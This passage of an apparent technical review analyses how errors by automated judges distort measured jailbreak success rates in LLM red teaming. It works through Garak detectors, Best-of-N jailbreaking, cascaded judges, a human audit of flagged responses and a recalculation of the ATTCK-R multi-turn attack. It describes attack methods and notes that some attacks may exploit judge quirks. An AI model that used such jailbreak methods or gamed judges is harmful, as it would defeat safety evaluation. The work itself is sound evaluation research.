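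Erez and colleagues then replaced the detectors with Grok one at a time, starting where the gain in accuracy was largest. The first few replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. The next group raised accuracy to 88.6%, for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements. Replacing all the detectors lowered it to 89.3% and added $5.25 to a scan that costs between $14 and $15. Nearly half of Grok's input tokens went to one category, Latent Injection, where the gain was two percentage points. Ranking the replacements by gain per dollar would suit a tight budget better.

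The peak deserves less weight than the early gains because the drop after it is only 0.6 points, and the same labels were used both to choose the order of replacement and to score the result. A majority vote of Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone.

### A language model as the reference

All of these accuracies are rates of agreement with the verifier, GPT-5.2. To check it, one of the researchers labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and agreed with it on 93% of them. Of the 14 disagreements, 10 were false positives by the verifier and 4 were false negatives, so it overstated the success rate on this sample by three percentage points.

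That is good enough for the main conclusion. Suppose the verifier is wrong about 7% of all responses. If Grok made every one of the same mistakes, its true accuracy would be 82% instead of 89%, and if it made none of them, 96%. For the built-in detectors the corresponding range is 65% to 79%. The ranges do not overlap, so Grok comes out ahead on average even if the verifier's errors all favoured it. (With only 200 labels, the verifier's own error rate could be as high as 11%, and then the ranges would overlap slightly at the extremes.)

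The verifier is not accurate enough to settle close calls within a category. The 200 labels cover 25 categories, about eight each, and the verifier's errors are concentrated in a few of them. Four of its false positives were in Encoding, where it tended to count a partial decoding as a complete one, and three were in ANSI Escape. The detectors and Grok differ by two points on Encoding and 0.3 points on ANSI Escape, so these data can't show which judge is better in either category. In the Topic category, no judge agreed with the verifier more than 63% of the time, and the verifier made three of its four false negatives there. Erez and colleagues sensibly suggest that when every judge does badly, the definition of success may be at fault, and the attack may need to be rewritten or removed.

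Using a model as the reference can also inflate the scores of judges that resemble it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the reference, because a wrong answer counted as correct when both models chose it. The inflation was worst for models from the same company as the reference, but accurate models tended to share errors across companies as well. In the Garak study, GPT-4o comes from the same company as the verifier, and Grok is also a language model. String-matching rules probably share fewer of the verifier's mistakes. If so, the measured 17-point gap between the detectors and Grok is somewhat larger than the true gap.

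More human labels would settle this, but they are slow to collect. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months producing several hundred labelled examples for PyRIT. The team had already seen its language-model judges flag harmless replies that sounded dangerous and pass harmful ones with disclaimers, but it could not say how often. PyRIT now prints a judge's measured accuracy beside the scan results, looking it up by the judge's exact configuration, including the model, prompt and temperature.

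### Error bars that are not confidence intervals

Erez and colleagues draw an error bar around each success rate, from ASR − r to ASR + r, where r is the share of responses on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. They report uncertainty of up to ±33 points. They call these confidence intervals, but the bars are the limits from the algebra above. If the verifier is always right, the true rate in the sample must lie within them.

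But if the verifier is always right, the bar is unnecessary, because the verifier's labels give the true success rate. Suppose Grok flags 30 of 100 responses, including 18 that the verifier does not flag, and the verifier flags 2 that Grok does not. They disagree on 20 responses, so the bar runs from 10% to 50%. The verifier's labels give a success rate of 30 − 18 + 2, or 14%, which rules out the upper half of the bar. If the verifier is sometimes wrong, the true rate may lie outside the bar.

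As the number of prompts grows, these bars settle at the disagreement rate, whereas a 95% confidence interval would keep narrowing. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Where Grok and the verifier agreed on everything, as they did on Divergence, the bar disappears, but 10 successes in 100 independent attempts would still give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17%.

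Erez and colleagues also noticed that the bars for a given attack were about equally wide for all three targets, and they propose reusing the widths in future scans. The HarmBench results are a reason not to, because the same classifier's error rates differed greatly between sets of responses. If Erez and colleagues pooled the agreement rate over the three targets, that calculation alone would make the widths match.

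Garak now calculates ordinary confidence intervals. According to *Reporting*, a page of its current documentation, the scanner resamples its results many times to find a range for each success rate, provided there are at least 30 results. It adjusts the range for the detector's recall and false-positive rate if they have been measured, and otherwise assumes that the detector is perfect. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* notes that some detectors have not been measured yet. The others were measured against labels that came partly from people and partly from language models, so the adjustment is open to some of the same doubt about the reference.

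### Sending flagged responses to a second judge

Testers can keep a cheap judge and have a second judge check whatever it flags. Noumi and colleagues recommend this and calculate how much it should help. Their first judge is the pattern-matching scorer described earlier, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The second has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A response counts as a success only if both judges flag it.

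If 5% of 2,000 attempts succeed, there are 100 successes and 1,900 failures. The first judge flags 90 of the successes and 570 of the failures, so its precision is 14%. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, it keeps about 77 of the 90 real successes and 57 of the 570 false positives, which raises precision to 57%. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate is 3 for the first judge and 8.5 for the second. Multiplying these ratios shows that being flagged by both judges raises the odds that an attempt is a real success by a factor of 25.5.

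The observed success rate also falls from 33% to 6.7%, close to the true rate of 5%. However, this takes 660 extra judge calls, and the number of missed attacks rises from 10 to 23. Attacks that the first judge misses never reach the second, so the first stage should have high recall, even if that means many false alarms.

The calculation depends heavily on the word "independent". A refusal that quotes the harmful request may fool both judges, particularly if they are the same model with two different prompts. Noumi and colleagues represent this with a number, ρ, for how far the second judge follows the first one's mistakes. A simple version is to let the second judge repeat the first verdict a share ρ of the time and judge independently otherwise:

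| ρ | Genuine successes kept | False positives kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 77 | 57 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 78 | 108 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 79 | 160 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 83 | 314 | 21% |
| 1 (always repeats) | 90 | 570 | 14% |

If the second judge repeats one in ten of the first judge's verdicts, over a third of the gain in precision is lost. At ρ = 1, the second judge adds cost without improving precision.

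These are model calculations based on assumed error rates, not measurements. Noumi and colleagues had no labelled data to measure precision on their own platform. They also had not yet built the second judge there and were using a simple rule-based scorer in its place.

Measurements from other kinds of judging give some idea of how much the judges' errors will overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors language models made when choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At 92% accuracy, this means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. If the second judge in the example let through 60% of the first judge's false positives instead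 of 10%, the precision would be about 18%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two-stage judging on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. A fast classifier judged every item and passed the ones it was unsure about to a language model. The researchers expected the two designs to make different mistakes, but on one classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The main benefit of combining the judges was lower cost. With language models from the vendors' cheaper ranges, no combination beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the confidence threshold for passing items on.

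Neither study concerns red teaming, and Rao and Callison-Burch sent uncertain verdicts for a second check, whereas Noumi and colleagues send positive ones. Still, using a second judge from another company clearly doesn't guarantee independence. Pairing unlike judges looks more promising. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and small open ones, though the small ones were right only about two thirds of the time. In the Garak study, rules and language models were strong in different categories, which is the sort of difference a second check needs. Testers would have to measure whether their errors also differ on individual responses within a category.

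### Responses that nobody could score

Recording attempts that the judge could not score as failed attacks lowers the measured recall, as the PyRIT example showed. It also lowers the measured false-positive rate, so the net effect depends on which attempts go missing. Let u₁ be the share of genuine successes that go unscored, and u₀ the share of failed attempts. Noumi and colleagues give the observed rates as

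observed recall = (1 − β)(1 − u₁)

observed false-positive rate = α(1 − u₀)

The ratio of the two, which determines precision at a given base rate, is therefore the judge's usual ratio multiplied by (1 − u₁)/(1 − u₀). If unscored responses are a random sample, this factor is 1 and precision does not change. If successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to trigger a block or an error, the factor is below 1 and precision falls.

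Return to the judge with α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, and to 2,000 attempts of which 100 succeed. Suppose it cannot score 30 of the genuine successes and 95 of the failures (u₁ = 0.30, u₀ = 0.05). It flags 59.5 of the remaining successes on average and 180.5 of the remaining failures, 240 in all. Precision falls from 31% to 25%. The success rate depends on what happens to the 125 unscored attempts:

| Treatment of the 125 attempts | Reported success rate | Corrected for α and β |
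|---|---|---|
| Recorded as failed attacks | 240/2,000 = 12.0% | 2.7% |
| Left out of the total | 240/1,875 = 12.8% | 3.7% |
| None missing (judge scores all 2,000) | 275/2,000 = 13.75% | 5.0% |

Recording the unscored attempts as failures makes the target look almost twice as safe as it is. Leaving them out gives a better estimate, but it is still too low because successes are underrepresented among the scored attempts. Testers can justify only a range. The scored attempts contain about 70 genuine successes, and the 125 unscored attempts could contain from 0 to 125 more, so the true rate is between 3.5% and 9.8%, before accounting for sampling error.

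Two other tools, Garak and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, leave unscored results out of the total and count them separately. Garak does this for each attack. The *Scoring Policy* for Inspect gives an example with four samples: one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict from the grading model. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the two scored samples. If the model being tested ignores the required format, Inspect marks the answer wrong and keeps it in the total, but if the grading model produces nonsense, the sample gets no score. The counts can still mislead when testers repeat a sample. With the default settings, Inspect combines one correct answer and one unscored repeat into a single correct sample and reports no unscored samples.

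Responses blocked by a content filter are harder to classify. According to Microsoft's documentation, PyRIT's refusal judge counts a completely blocked response as a refusal without examining it, and scores a partly blocked one in the usual way. Counting a completely blocked response as a refusal is reasonable if the filter is part of the product being tested, because the attacker received nothing. But testers who want to know what the model would do behind a different filter, or none, most need to see the blocked responses.

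## Stopping at the first judged success: Best-of-N sampling

With HarmBench and Garak, a wrong verdict changes only the reported numbers, but in Best-of-N sampling it can also end the search. Testers send the target one harmful request, called a goal, with small random changes. If the judge flags the response, they count the goal as broken and move on to the next one. If not, they vary the request again and retry, up to N attempts. The attack success rate is therefore the share of goals broken.

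Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, testing it on 159 requests from HarmBench with up to 10,000 attempts at each. GPT-4o judged the responses using HarmBench's grading instructions. When asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. Much of this increase came from repeated attempts, since only about one response in five was harmful when they sent a successful prompt again.

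Unusually, Hughes and colleagues read every flagged response and removed the false positives, so these rates do not depend on the judge alone.

### How false positives add up

Suppose the target never gives in. Every attempt is a failure, and the judge recognises it as one with probability 1 − α. If the judge's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, it gets all N right with probability (1 − α)^N. Therefore

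probability of a false success = 1 − (1 − α)^N

| False-positive rate (α) | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A judge that mislabels one in every 1,000 failed attempts as a success would be excellent for HarmBench, where its false positives could add at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate. But with 1,000 attempts per goal, the same judge would record a false success on 63% of goals against a target that never complied. The lowest false-positive rate in the audits of the HarmBench classifier was 0.6%, and at that rate a false success becomes more likely than not after about 115 attempts. To keep the risk of a false success below 5% over 10,000 attempts, the false-positive rate α would have to be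 under about 1 in 195,000.

For a given average error rate, this is the worst case. False positives may instead cluster in a few goals where the target's answers confuse the judge. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand average comes entirely from 1% of goals, on which the judge mistakes a tenth of failures for successes. After 1,000 attempts per goal, it would report false successes on only those goals, a rate of 1% instead of 63%. Real judges probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the average α does not show where.

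### The precision ceiling

Some attempts do succeed against most targets. Suppose every attempt has the same chance π of actually succeeding. The chance that an attempt succeeds and the judge flags it is a = π(1 − β), and the chance that it fails but the judge flags it is b = (1 − π)α.

For the first flag to come at attempt k and be genuine, the judge must pass k − 1 responses and then flag a real success. The probability of that is (1 − a − b)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up from k = 1 to N gives the chance that the search ends with a genuine success:

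S_N = [a/(a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N]

The second bracket is the chance that the judge flags at least one attempt. Dividing by it leaves a/(a + b), the judge's precision, for any N. Raising N therefore makes the search more likely to end with a flag, but doesn't change the chance that the flag is correct.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for systems that generate many candidate answers and submit one that an automatic checker accepts. As N grows, S_N levels off at the precision, so verified success cannot exceed it.

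Take the judge from the first example again, with α = 0.10, β = 0.15 and π = 0.05:

| Attempts allowed per goal (N) | Goals reported broken | Goals whose first flag is genuine | Goals with a genuine success, if all N attempts are run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 77% | 24% | 40% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 31% | 99% |

At N = 100, the reported success rate almost exactly matches the share of goals on which the target can be broken. But for 69% of goals, the saved response is a harmless one that the judge mistook for a success. The reported rate would also be almost 100% for a target that never produced a harmful response, so it can't be used to distinguish the two targets.

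Reading the flagged responses and removing the false positives lowers the reported rate to the one in the third column. The target still looks safer than it is, because a search that stopped at a false positive never used its remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that their success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened out at large N, and they attributed this misleading appearance of a limit to the flags they had rejected. They had already added extra stopping criteria so that fewer searches would end on false positives. They suggest using a judge with fewer false positives and resuming each search where it stopped. In the example, a reviewer who resumed the searches would read about three flagged responses for each genuine one.

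Missed successes do less harm here than in a fixed benchmark, because the search continues and can produce another success. This can reverse the ranking of the judges. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, the larger Qwen model caught a much smaller share of successes than the HarmBench classifier (17% against 97%) but also wrongly flagged a much smaller share of failures (0.9% against 16%). If those rates held on a target with π = 0.05, the classifier would end the search after 5 attempts on average, and the response it flagged would be a real success 24% of the time. Qwen would take about 57 attempts and be right half the time. (Qwen's false-positive rate rests on three responses, so its precision could easily be well above or below this.) Qwen loses this advantage if it misses every success of a certain kind, because more attempts would not help.

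False positives do fairly little harm when the number of attempts, N, is small. Iyengar proves that they can lower the chance of ending with a genuine success by at most N times the false-positive rate, α. With α = 0.001 and ten attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point. With 1,000 attempts, the bound is 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss.

### Asking the judge again

Having the judge score each response several times and taking a majority vote might raise precision, but Iyengar shows that it can also lower it. Voting lowers the ceiling on precision whenever it increases false flags by a larger factor than genuine ones.

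Suppose that 15% of failed attempts are confusing, and that the judge flags each of them two-thirds of the time and never flags the others. Its overall false-positive rate is still 10%. Suppose also that it flags any given success 85% of the time. With enough votes, the judge flags every genuine success, which raises recall from 85% to 100%, but it also flags every confusing failure, which raises α from 10% to 15%. At π = 0.05, precision falls from 31% to 26%.

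Iyengar found that real language-model judges met the condition for harm on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judges. Neither set involves red teaming, but the condition applies to any judge, and testers can check whether theirs meets it by scoring a labelled sample several times.

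### Hard goals collect the false positives

The analysis so far assumes that all goals are equally hard, in which case the precision of the reported successes doesn't depend on N. When goals differ in difficulty, precision falls as N grows. Attacks on easy goals succeed early, and most of those successes are real. Hard goals stay in the search longer, and each additional sample is another chance for the judge to mark a failed attack as a success.

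Imagine 100 goals and a much better judge than before, with α = 0.001 and β = 0.15. Half the goals succeed on 5% of attempts and the other half never succeed:

| Attempts allowed per goal (N) | Goals reported broken | With a genuine first flag | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 95% |
| 100 | 54.2 | 48.3 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 81.6 | 48.9 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 48.9 | 49% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts nearly doubles the reported success rate and finds almost nothing new.

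Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this pattern in code generation. They had language models write short programs repeatedly until one passed the standard tests of a programming benchmark, either HumanEval or MBPP. These tests acted as the judge, and much larger hidden test sets supplied the reference labels. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts because the tasks were mostly either very easy or very hard for a given model, and the later attempts were mostly on the hard ones.

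They also found that a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could match a single attempt by GPT-4o. In red teaming, the counterpart of a weak programmer is a well-defended target, where the judge's precision is also low.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making when a false pass does harm. They gave one point for a correct program, deducted a penalty for a false pass, and gave nothing when no program passed. At a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they deducted nothing for making more attempts. At a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

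Their scoring implies a stopping rule. If a false success loses c points, another attempt is worthwhile only while the next flag has more than a c/(1 + c) chance of being genuine, which is 80% when c is 4. When all attempts are alike, this chance never changes, so testers should either go on indefinitely or not start. A limit in between makes sense only because goals differ. In the example with 100 goals, the best limit is about 53 attempts per goal when the penalty is four points.

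Red teams should not adopt the limit of five. A red team that stops early may leave a real weakness for an attacker to find, and Stroebl and colleagues' scoring does not penalize that. Their tests also had no false negatives, and they could not explain why the best limit was much higher for some models than for others. Red teams can still apply the principle that a success after many failed attempts deserves more suspicion than an early one.

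### People check the flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this on actual attacks. It uses 6,642 human labels, all for responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The responses came from five attacks, including Best-of-N, on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

To compare judges, the researchers drew a sample of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and target. Random guessing would be right half the time on this sample, and most of the judges did little better. Adjusting their thresholds would not have fixed this. One judge, JailJudge, gives a numerical score, and the usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. On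 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Panels of judges did not help much either. On several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Their average scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings. Three judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the other judges were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been the same in both cases.

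These accuracy figures cover only flagged responses, which are the difficult ones to judge. In this report's first example, the judge flagged 275 of 2,000 attempts and correctly passed 1,710 of the rest. A second judge that passed the same responses but guessed at random on the 275 would still be right about 92% of all attempts. The audit therefore does not show that judges are no better than chance in general. For Best-of-N, accuracy on flagged responses is more useful than overall accuracy, because a flagged response ends the search.

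The precision is uncertain because the preprint contains an error. It reports 1,437 harmful labels, or 78% of the total, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, and the other 5,205 labels make up 78%. Either the percentage is wrong or the preprint has swapped the two classes. The calculations below use a precision of 22%, which fits better with the conclusion that the judge's mistakes account for many attacks' success rates. Anyone who relies on this figure should first count the labels in the published data.

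#### The changed ranking

On the smallest target, Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack, and Best-of-N dropped to last place.

This correction estimates how often the first flag is genuine, so it suits a search that stops there. It does not estimate how often the attack could break the target, because it leaves out successes that the judge missed and those that would have come later if a false positive had not ended the search. In the earlier example with N = 100, it would reduce a reported success rate of 100% to 31%, although the attack could succeed on nearly every goal. The new ranking is good evidence that a judged success from Best-of-N is less likely to be genuine than one from the other attacks. Testing whether Best-of-N is really the weakest attack would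 require a search that continued past the false positives.

The correction also does not apply to the rates Hughes and colleagues published, because they had already removed the false positives by hand. However, their criterion was generous, since they counted a response as a success if it gave relevant information, even if that information was incomplete.

#### Attacks that optimise a score

Some of the attacks in the audit refine their prompts step by step. According to the human ratings, the responses did not become more clearly harmful along the way, and the judges' scores and accuracy showed no consistent improvement. The researchers suspect that these attacks exploit quirks of the judge, or of whatever other score they optimise, without getting closer to real harm.

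The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Suppose a fifth of the flagged responses are harmful at both the first and last steps. Precision has not changed, but if the attack raised the number of flagged responses from 50 to 200 in every 1,000 attempts, genuine successes would have risen from 10 to 40. The researchers acknowledge that their selection probably removed many refusals and made the early responses look more harmful. They also mention a simpler explanation, that these attacks stop the model refusing but have little effect on how harmful its answer is.

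### How many flags are enough

The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flag is genuine with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k flags is genuine is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 95% confidence, k must be at least

ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

At a precision of 22%, this comes to 12.1, so testers need 13 flags. At 50%, they need 5. If the true precision in the audit was 78%, they would need 2.

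However, flags for the same goal are unlikely to be independent. They come from one request to one target, and if the judge misclassifies the target's usual way of deflecting that request, it will do so repeatedly. At the extreme, 22% of goals might produce only genuine flags and the other 78% only false ones, in which case more flags for a goal would add no evidence that the first was genuine.

For cases in between, suppose that the precision varies from goal to goal around an average of 22%, following a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The spread determines the correlation between two flags on the same goal:

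| Correlation between flags on the same goal | Flags needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.2 | about 90 |
| 0.3 | about 545 |

Even a modest correlation makes the approach impractical, because some goals have a precision close to zero and a long search will collect any required number of flags on those too. A judge with α = 0.001 would produce 13 false positives in about 13,000 attempts at a goal that cannot be broken. Having someone read two or three of the flagged responses would usually be cheaper than collecting dozens more, and it shows which goals are really broken.

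The audit also suggests using only requests that judges handle well. Keeping the 41 requests out of a hundred that were easiest to judge raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Their error rate is still high for a search that a single false positive can end. Dropping the other requests also changes what the benchmark measures, since the remaining ones may not be those a developer most needs to test.

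### Forecasting the success rate at large N

Running 10,000 attempts on every goal is expensive, so several researchers have tried to predict the result from a smaller test. Hughes and colleagues found that their success rates roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

with constants a and b fitted to each target (this a is unrelated to the one above). From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for targets that ended up with high success rates. Because the fit used the hand-corrected results, it also inherited the plateaus that false positives had caused.

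Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the differences between goals. Each goal has its own probability of a judged success per attempt, and they assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution. The share of unbroken goals then shrinks as a power of N. The power, written here as g, depends on how many goals are very hard. After n attempts per goal, the forecast for N attempts is

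ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^g

For example, if 60% of goals are broken after 100 attempts and g is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Across three attacks, two targets and two judges, forecasts of the rate at 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Assuming that each goal's observed success rate was its true rate gave an average error of 12 points.

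The "ground truth" in this comparison is the success rate according to the judge after 1,000 attempts. For random text changes tried on Llama 3.1 8B, that rate was 98% with the HarmBench classifier and 88% with a language-model judge. The forecasts were 96% and 89%. Each forecast was within 2 percentage points of its own judge's rate, but the two judges differed by 10 points. Feng and colleagues' method predicts verdicts well, but it predicts risk only to the extent that the verdicts are right.

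If a target never complies and α = 0.001, the judged success rate is still 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A perfect forecast of the judge's verdicts at 1,000 attempts would therefore overstate the true rate by 63 percentage points. False positives also conflict with the beta distribution, which allows a goal's probability of a judged success on each attempt to be arbitrarily close to zero. If the judge has the same α on every goal, that probability can never be below α, so every goal eventually counts as broken.

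In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law and argues, using a model from physics, that the exponent keeps changing as N grows. Biroli fitted five parameters to tests with up to 100 variations of each prompt and predicted the results at 10,000 variations more accurately than Feng and colleagues' method did on the same data.

The main fit treats every flag from a judge called Granite Guardian as genuine. Biroli also ran the HarmBench classifier on the same responses and had people check a sample of 500 without seeing the verdicts:

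| Judge | Responses flagged | Flags that people found harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.3% | 79% |

In 10,000 attempts per prompt on Qwen2.5-3B, Granite judged at least 90 attempts successful for each of the 400 prompts. The HarmBench classifier found no successful attempts for five prompts, and for 39 prompts there were none that both judges counted as successful. The success rate at N = 10,000 is therefore 100% under Granite, 99% under the HarmBench classifier and 90% when both must agree. The number of attempts needed to break the hardest prompt varies much more. It is about 100 under Granite and, based on the fitted model, about 20,000 under the HarmBench classifier.

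Biroli's forecasts were about as accurate when repeated with the stricter labels. This is reassuring about the shape of the curve, but as Biroli says, the absolute levels depend on the judge and don't measure how often people would consider the responses harmful.

The fitting method can allow for false positives by replacing each success probability p with ε + (1 − ε)p, where ε is the false-positive rate, though the main results set ε to zero. That expression still assumes that the judge catches every genuine success, but the human check suggests that it misses some. Among responses that neither judge flagged, people found 3% harmful (95% confidence interval 1% to 9%). These responses made up about 95% of the total, so even at the 1% lower bound, both judges would have missed more harmful responses than Granite correctly flagged (about 0.6% of the total).

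## Letting the judge steer a conversation: the ATTCK-R error analysis

In Best-of-N sampling, a verdict affects the search only by ending it. *ATTCK-R* describes an attacker that also uses each verdict to plan its next prompt, so a judge error can change the conversation as well as miscount it or cut it short. The researchers, from George Mason University and Amazon, published the judge's confusion matrix and an analysis of how the judge's errors affect their results, so readers can redo the calculation.

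For each harmful goal, an attacker model holds a conversation of up to eight turns with the target. After every turn, the judge (GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model) marks the response as no violation, a violation or a severe violation, and the attacker model receives that verdict before it writes the next prompt. The first severe violation ends the attack, and the goal counts as broken. If eight turns pass without one, the attacker model picks an earlier point in the conversation and resumes from there with a new plan. It gets three tries per goal, so the judge can give up to 24 verdicts per goal. The attack success rate, which is the share of goals broken, averaged 0.706 over eight open-weight targets, each instructed in its system prompt to refuse harmful requests.

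### Redoing the correction

To measure the judge's errors, two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 samples from the conversations, of which 279 were usable. With violations and severe violations merged, the verdicts compare as follows:

| | People: no violation | People: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: no violation | 142 | 18 |
| Judge: violation | 15 | 104 |

The false-positive rate is 15/157, or 9.6%, and the false-negative rate is 18/122, or 14.8%. *ATTCK-R* rounds these up to α = 0.12 and β = 0.15 to allow for sampling error, and then solves the usual formula for the true success rate:

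true ASR = (observed ASR − α)/(1 − α − β) = (0.706 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12 − 0.15)

The paper gives the result as about 0.70, but 0.586/0.73 is 0.80, or 0.81 with the unrounded error rates. Working forwards confirms this, because if the true rate were 0.70, the judge's measured rate would be 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.73, or 0.63.

The paper also puts the true rate between 0.68 and 0.73, and treats ±0.025 as the margin of error on its success rates. A correct calculation raises the estimate by about 0.10, four times that margin. Accounting for sampling error in the two error rates gives a 95% range of roughly 0.74 to 0.87, which does not overlap the paper's range. The paper's mistake makes the attack look weaker than it should, because with these error rates the judge understates any success rate above 44%.

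Even so, 0.80 is not a good estimate of the share of goals the attack actually broke. The formula requires error rates for the same thing that the success rate measures. This success rate is the share of whole goals with a severe violation, whereas the matrix covers single verdicts and counts any violation. The two annotators settled their disagreements about whether a violation had occurred, but not about its severity, so the verdict that ends an attack has no agreed reference label.

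### Are 95% of the reported successes genuine?

*ATTCK-R* next estimates how often judge error alone could produce a success. It puts the rate of false severe verdicts at about 5%, adds a term for a run of milder false positives over an average conversation of 4.5 turns, and gets

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12^3.5 ≈ 0.051

From this the paper concludes that about 95% of reported successes are genuine.

The second term does not belong there, since milder violations never count as a success, but it is too small to matter. The trouble is with the first. It is the chance of a false severe verdict on one failed turn, and an attack has many turns. The accumulation formula from Best-of-N sampling, 1 − (1 − α)^N, gives the chance that the judge marks a goal as broken when the target never produces a severe violation. Like the paper, it assumes independent errors:

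| False severe verdicts per turn | After 8 turns | After 24 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 2% | 15% | 38% |
| 1% | 8% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

With the paper's own figure of 5%, a target that never failed would appear broken in 34% of eight-turn conversations and on 71% of goals after three full tries. The paper happens to report almost exactly the same success rate, 71%, but this is a coincidence.

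The paper argues that a longer conversation protects against judge error because success requires sustained violations over four or five turns. But in its published procedure, one severe verdict is enough for success. In one of the example conversations, that verdict comes on the second turn, right after a verdict of no violation.

A second problem would remain even if every attack had only one turn. The 5% is the share of failed turns that get a false severe verdict, but the paper treats it as the share of severe verdicts that are false. The precision formula shows that these can differ widely. If the judge catches 85% of genuine severe violations, 95% of its severe verdicts will be right only if about 53% of all turns are genuine severe violations. At that rate, most attacks would end within two turns, but the paper reports an average of four or five.

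### Why the real figure is probably lower

The paper's results suggest that 71% is too pessimistic. On one target, Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on only 45% of goals. If the judge made independent errors on 5% of turns, false successes alone would exceed 45% after twelve turns, and a goal that resists all three tries should normally get more than twelve turns. So for this target, either the error rate was below 5% or the errors were not independent.

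Both are plausible. As the HarmBench audits suggested, clear refusals are easier to judge than evasive answers. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a study of models that take spoken input, compared a GPT-4.1 judge with two annotators and sorted responses into refusals, off-topic deflections and jailbreaks. Of the 107 human labels of "refusal", the judge called none a jailbreak. Of the 138 labels of "deflection", it called 23 a jailbreak, or 17%. The combined false-positive rate of 9.4% is close to that of the judge in *ATTCK-R*, but it is too high for refusals and too low for deflections. A target that refuses bluntly might get through 24 turns without a false severe verdict. But the example conversations in *ATTCK-R* contain plenty of deflection, such as bland templates and general safety advice. In one of them, though, the target deflected up to the eighth turn without a severe verdict.

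Judge errors also tend to repeat. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge scored each record of an AI agent's work twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56% of records. That test repeated identical inputs, whereas successive turns of a conversation are only similar. If errors do repeat from turn to turn, false positives will cluster on a few goals, as they could in Best-of-N sampling.

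In the extreme case where errors repeat perfectly, the judge would always misread the same 5% of goals and never misread the rest. It would then report 5% of unbreakable goals as broken, however many turns the attack had. The paper's figure of 5.1% is close to this, so it fits perfectly repeating errors, even though the calculation behind it assumes that errors are independent.

### Error rates per verdict and per goal

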